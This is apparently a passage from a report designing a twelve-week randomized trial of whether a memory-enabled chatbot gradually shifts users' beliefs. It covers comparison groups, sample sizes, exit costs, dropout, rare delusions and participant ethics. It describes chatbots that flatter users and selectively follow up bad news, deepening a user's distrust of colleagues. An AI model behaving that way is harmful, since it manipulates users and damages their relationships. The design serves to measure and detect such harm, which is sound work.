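Suppose researchers specify in advance the pattern from the example of the woman and her colleagues, in which the chatbot follows up on bad news more often than good news. For the trial, they would recruit regular chatbot users and randomly assign them to four groups for twelve weeks.

| Group | What participants do | What comparing it with the tested model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Use the chatbot as the company offers it, with memory switched on | |
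| Neutral version | Use the same model, altered to follow up good and bad news equally | The effect of the suspected pattern |
| Static information | Read a short article each week about getting on with colleagues and relatives | Whether a chatbot affects people differently from advice that can't respond to them |
| No contact | Go without chatbots | The overall effect of having the chatbot |

The neutral version is the most important comparison and the hardest to build. Researchers could instruct the model to behave differently, but users can undo such instructions by asking for another style. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, compared with less than 0.25 for models whose internal activity the researchers had altered. Altering that activity requires access to the model's internals, so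 for most commercial chatbots the company would have to help. It can also have unintended effects. When Kirk and colleagues raised the warmth from the lowest to the highest setting they tried, sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent.

Keeping people away from chatbots is difficult too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, managed it for two weeks by adapting a method from experiments in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 chatbot addresses. Because the control group also gave up AI assistants, the two groups had more similar expectations than if the control group had carried on as usual. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81 percent complied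 fully, but fewer would probably manage twelve weeks.

A difference between the chatbot and the articles wouldn't by itself show manipulation, since a good conversation may help people think. For political topics, another standard is the deliberative poll, in which people discuss an issue with one another after reading balanced material. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as such a poll, that counts in its favour. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares attitude changes in these polls with those in 4,088 conversations with AI models. The match was incomplete, because the polls reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans and the study found no evidence that the conversations did.

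### Weekly ratings and a break

The trial should measure beliefs that matter to the participants. In one part of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people described a real decision they faced, and a language model turned it into a statement they could rate. In this trial, participants would name a person or group they have had some friction with, then rate from 0 to 100 how much that person or group is working against them. They would also rate a few statements they have no reason to discuss with a chatbot, to show how much ratings change without such discussion.

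Participants would give these ratings at the start and every week for twelve weeks, on a separate website and before that day's first conversation. After the twelfth week, everyone would go without chatbots for four weeks and then answer again. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a similar break with 124 people, who judged 20 moral dilemmas again two weeks after discussing them with a model. The delay gave them time to forget their earlier answers and made their judgements less likely to reflect short-lived compliance.

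To compare the tested model with the neutral version, researchers can describe each person's ratings as a line:

Bᵢₜ = (a + uᵢ) + (b + vᵢ + cTᵢ)t + eᵢₜ

Here Bᵢₜ is person i's rating in week t. In the neutral group, the average rating starts at a and changes by b points a week. Person i's starting rating and weekly change differ from the average by uᵢ and vᵢ. Tᵢ is 1 for the tested model and 0 for the neutral version, and eᵢₜ is random weekly variation. The trial is designed to estimate c, the extra change per week with the tested model. Kirk and colleagues used models of this kind. Researchers should also plot the weekly averages, because beliefs may jump early and then drift back, which a straight line would hide.

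Kirk and colleagues also gave participants weekly tasks in which the model tried to influence their moral judgements and charitable donations. They plan to report those results separately. The results may be the first good data on whether such influence grows with repetition.

### How many people

Suppose the tested model moves people by half a point a week more than the neutral version. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

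n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With an SD of 20 points, the formula becomes 6,272 ÷ d².

| Situation | Difference | People per group |
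|---|---|---|
| After one week | 0.5 points | About 25,000 |
| After twelve weeks, if nothing fades | 6 points | About 175 |
| After twelve weeks, if a third of the comparison group gets the same influence elsewhere | 4 points | About 390 |
| After twelve weeks, if each half point fades to 40 percent of its size every month | 2.4 points | About 1,100 |

Waiting twelve weeks therefore makes a half-point effect far easier to detect. But the figure of 175 assumes that every half point lasts, nobody drops out and the researchers compare only the final ratings. Allowing for fading alone raises the figure about sixfold.

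Using the earlier ratings would reduce the number of people needed. If people's first and last ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first rating roughly halves that number. Researchers could also compare slopes, which uses all thirteen ratings. If one person's ratings vary randomly by about 10 points from week to week, and people's underlying slopes have an SD of 1 point a week, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a point a week between the groups' average slopes. The 10-point and 1-point figures are guesses, so researchers would first have to estimate them in a small pilot.

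Recruiting more people is still worthwhile because the chatbot may have little effect on most users and change a few a great deal. The trial should therefore also compare the share of people in each group who moved by 30 points or more. Detecting a rise in that share from 2 to 5 percent takes about 585 people per group. A cautious plan would end with 1,100 per group. If a fifth drop out, that means starting with 1,375 per group, or 5,500 people in all. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, paying participants for an hour a week over twelve weeks would cost about £790,000.

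### What it costs to stop

Zablocki's measure of exit cost, asking people what bribe they would need to leave, is unreliable because they lose nothing by exaggerating. *PRISM-X* (2026) solved a similar problem when it asked people what they would pay for a week's subscription to a chatbot. Anyone who bid at least the cost price could buy access at that price, which did not depend on the bids. People therefore did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them, and the researchers used two examples to check that participants understood this.

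The same procedure works in reverse. Each participant states the smallest payment they would accept to go without chatbots for a week, and a computer then draws a random amount. If the draw is at least as high as the stated payment, the participant receives the amount drawn and a browser extension blocks their access. Otherwise they keep their access and receive nothing. Suppose a week without the chatbot is worth £30 to the woman in the example. If she asks for £60 and the computer draws £45, she keeps the chatbot but would have preferred the £45. If she asks for £10 and it draws £15, she has to give up the chatbot for half of what it is worth to her.

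Participants would give their figure in pounds before the trial and again in week twelve. £30 means more to a student than to a surgeon, so researchers should compare each person's second figure with their first. They should also ask whether the person has tried to use the chatbot less and failed.

Recruitment can distort this measure. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone with a higher exit cost. A trial with a no-contact group has the same problem. One remedy is to ask everyone how much they would need to be paid to give up AI before mentioning the four groups, then report how many people with high prices declined to take part.

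A second measure of exit cost is how people behave during and after a break from the chatbot. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study with four phases: normal use, a block that participants can bypass, a full block, and normal use again. The proposed trial could use a bypassable block in the first week of its break and count how often participants bypass it. After the break, it would record how many days participants took to return to the chatbot and how much they used it in the next two weeks.

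Researchers should take these figures from logs rather than self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had abstained for fourteen days reported less AI use than the control group. But among the 326 participants who shared their usage data, the groups did not differ significantly. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also found that existing dependence questionnaires didn't match young adults' own view of whether they were dependent.

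### Outside sources and confidants

The trial could test whether a chatbot narrows people's sources of information by giving participants ten minutes, at the start of the trial and again at the end, to answer factual questions related to their situation, such as what counts as bullying under their country's employment law. Participants could use any source they liked, and correct answers would earn a bonus. With their permission, a browser extension would record which sites they opened, but only during these sessions. Researchers would count how many sources other than a chatbot people used and how often they checked a chatbot's answer elsewhere.

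Participants would list up to five confidants, people with whom they discuss personal matters. Each week they would record which of them they had spoken to, for how long, and whether the friction came up. They would also count the meals they ate alone, because this is easier to remember accurately than how isolated they felt.

Two large experiments suggest that these measures can change within a month. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group and increased the frequency of in-person contact by 0.18. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of their French participants to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for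 28 days, and this group's loneliness increased. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family.

But Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of warmer models on social health, so the displacement may come from using a chatbot at all rather than from its warmth. The proposed trial could distinguish these explanations because it has both a neutral version and a no-contact group. Random assignment matters because loneliness can be a cause of chatbot use as well as an effect. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, which may have made them lonelier.

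### The opposing case and endorsement

Someone can be very sure of a belief and still understand the case against it. At the start and end of the trial, participants would have five minutes to write the most convincing innocent explanation of what their colleagues or relatives had done. Raters who didn't know the writer's group would score whether the explanation covered the incidents the person had reported, and whether a reasonable colleague could have offered it. A bonus for high scores would encourage people to try. If the woman's explanations scored lower after twelve weeks and the neutral group's did not, the chatbot would have weakened her understanding of the case against her belief, regardless of how her rating changed.

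The writing exercise could itself change people's minds, as they might convince themselves. Only a random half of each group should do it, so that researchers can compare the two halves.

To measure endorsement, researchers would show people how the chatbot had influenced them. After her final rating, the woman might learn that the chatbot had followed up on 19 of the 20 slights she mentioned but only 1 of the 20 kindnesses. She would then say whether she would have agreed to this beforehand, and rate her colleagues again.

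People's approval may itself result from the influence, as with religious converts. To check for this, members of the no-contact group can judge the same figures without names or messages attached. If they object far more often than people who talked to the tested model, those people's approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried something similar while people were still chatting. For two weeks, a browser extension flagged flattery, overconfidence and other problems in the conversations of 45 frequent users. Nearly all of them said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not clearly change. The extension assessed only the latest exchange and some recent history, so it could not have shown a pattern that took twelve weeks to appear. In the proposed trial, researchers must withhold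 such feedback until after the last measurement, because it would otherwise change the influence they are trying to observe.

### Dropout, repeated questions and model updates

Dropout can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that 100 people use the tested model and their average rating for distrust of their colleagues doesn't change, but 20 of them fall by 10 points and then quit because the chatbot annoys them. The remaining 80 will have risen by 2.5 points on average, so the chatbot will appear to have increased distrust.

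Dropout rates vary between studies. Carrillo and colleagues kept fewer than a third of the people who registered. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 percent of those who began talking to the model, with no difference between the groups. They paid by the hour, added a bonus for each completed week and let people miss one session a week. Zhao and colleagues kept 86 percent of the two-week group but 74 percent of the control group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group $5.71, which may explain the gap. The proposed trial should therefore pay every group the same for answering questions and keep paying people who stop using the chatbot. It should also report how the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out.

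Asking someone the same question thirteen times can strengthen a belief, because people may want to appear consistent and because reading a statement repeatedly can make it seem truer. All four groups answer the same questions, so this effect would cancel out when the groups are compared, unless the weekly question prompted the woman to ask her chatbot whether her colleagues really were against her. To check for this, researchers could question a random fifth of each group only at the start, after twelve weeks and after the break. Alternating between "they are working against me" and "they treat me fairly" would also reduce the repetition.

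Companies can change a model in the middle of a trial. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' political judgements every day for a month. For most of them, scores given 25 days apart differed on average by about as much as scores given one day apart. For Mistral, the average difference grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because the system changed once, mid-month. Ideally, the company would keep one version available for the whole trial. Otherwise, researchers should run the same test conversations with the chatbot every day and have participants start in different weeks. An update would then reach some people in their second week and others in their ninth, so researchers could separate its effect from the effect of longer use. Wardle and colleagues recommend publishing prompts and analysis plans in advance and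 disclosing exact model versions.

Finally, the woman's colleagues may really turn against her. Such events should be about equally common in every group at first, and researchers could record them by asking participants each week what has happened. But if the chatbot encourages her to accuse her colleagues, they may start avoiding her, which would make her suspicion true. Researchers shouldn't adjust their results for these events, because that would remove part of the chatbot's effect.

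### From transcripts to outcomes

A twelve-week trial is too slow for a company that releases several models a year. Such a trial would be more useful if it showed which patterns in a transcript predict later changes in people, because evaluators could then look for those patterns in short automated tests.

Raters who don't know the outcomes would code each week's conversations for the seven patterns described earlier, counting how often each pattern occurred and how often it could have. For the sixth pattern, for example, researchers would calculate the share of a person's doubts that the chatbot reinterpreted in week five and test whether that share predicts how far the person's rating moves between weeks five and six. Comparing different weeks for the same person removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as a suspicious temperament. Morrin and colleagues point to research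 on motivational interviewing, a counselling method, in which teams code transcripts for behaviours such as empathy and link them to clients' later outcomes.

Seven patterns and six outcomes make 42 possible links. At the 5 percent level, about two would appear significant by chance even if none were real. Researchers should therefore search for links in data from half of the participants and test the promising ones in data from the other half.

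A link that survives could still have another cause, because a bad week might make the woman both voice more doubts and trust people less. To test whether reinterpreting doubts causes the harm, researchers would need another version of the model that differs only in how it answers doubts. They may find little difference, since in Google DeepMind's policy studies the version that used more manipulative techniques was hardly more persuasive.

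### Severe but rare harm

Suppose that 3,000 people use the tested model for twelve weeks and none of them becomes delusional. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The result is therefore consistent with any rate from zero to just below 1 in 1,000. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use these tools, so a rate near 1 in 1,000 could mean about a million people becoming delusional.

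Some people become delusional without a chatbot, so researchers would have to detect an increase in the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 people in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each group. A trial would also exclude those most at risk, for ethical reasons.

Case-control studies need fewer participants to study a rare harm because they start with people who have already been harmed. Suppose researchers find 300 patients with a first episode of delusions, and 600 people of the same age and sex from the same area without one. In each group, 60 people had used a chatbot for over an hour a day in the three months before the patients' first symptoms. The odds of heavy use are 60 to 240 among the patients and 60 to 540 among the others, so the patients' odds are 2.25 times as high. If such episodes occur in 1 in 1,000 people, a trial would need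 300,000 participants to observe as many cases.

These invented figures wouldn't prove that chatbots cause delusions. Someone becoming ill may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness causes the heavy use. Dated logs help because they show when the heavy use began and whether the strange ideas came before it. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected episodes, ask patients to donate their transcripts, and link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

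A case-control study doesn't show how common the harm is, so companies would still have to count affected accounts among all their users. They could also run a large randomized trial by giving a less flattering model first to a random subset of users who had agreed to take part in research.

### Ethics, stopping rules and privacy

The proposed trial would compare a product that people already use with a version expected to be safer, because researchers can't ethically test a chatbot built to make people distrust their families. Participants would know from the start that the versions differ and that the study concerns how opinions change. They would learn only at the end which version they had and which pattern the researchers suspected. Consent is essential even when an experiment seems mild. Wardle and colleagues condemn a study that used chatbots to persuade members of the Reddit forum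 r/changemyview without their permission.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about sudden distress, but someone who is slowly being misled has no reason to press it. The proposed trial needs rules that don't depend on the participant noticing a problem. For example, a clinician would telephone anyone who reported suicidal thoughts, or whose rating rose by 30 points within two weeks while they slept under five hours a night. The clinician could end that person's access to the chatbot. Because this removes the people with the largest changes, researchers must count every intervention as an outcome and keep questioning the person, if they agree.

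An independent board should also be able to stop the whole trial. If five people are admitted to hospital with delusions and all five used the tested model rather than the neutral version, the board should worry, because this would happen only 1 time in 32 if the models were equally safe. Checking the results three times at equal intervals, each at the 5 percent level, would raise the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 11 percent when there is no real difference. A claim that the model changes beliefs therefore needs a stricter threshold of about 2.2 percent per check. For severe harm, the board could reasonably accept more false alarms.

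Taking the chatbot away may also distress participants. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, ten workers gave up chatbots for four days and were told beforehand that they could quit if it became too stressful. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 16 percent of people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt more negative towards it afterwards. Reducing use gradually before the four-week break would be kinder than blocking it suddenly, though it would make the start of the break less precise.

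At the end of the study, researchers should show each participant how their beliefs changed and what the chatbot tended to leave out. Wardle and colleagues doubt that the usual short debriefing is enough after a long conversation adapted to one person. Researchers should therefore check a month later whether participants still hold any belief the chatbot encouraged, and offer further help if they do.

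The transcripts would contain some of the most private things people write. The consent form for the two-week study of chat logs in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) allowed participants to redact messages and said their data would be deleted if they withdrew. It also said they would receive their $75 only if they completed everything, which puts pressure on people who want to leave. Deleting all the data of those who withdraw would also make selective dropout impossible to study. It would be better to pay people for each completed week and let them delete their transcripts while leaving their numerical ratings in the study. Researchers should report how many messages people redacted, since these may include the most important ones.

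A detailed story about a small office can identify everyone in it, even with the names removed. The woman's sister and colleagues also appear in her transcripts, and none of them agreed to take part. Wardle and colleagues suggest several levels of access. The public could see the codes and ratings, while approved researchers would read transcripts only on a secure system. If a language model does the coding, it should run on that system too, so no other company receives the conversations.
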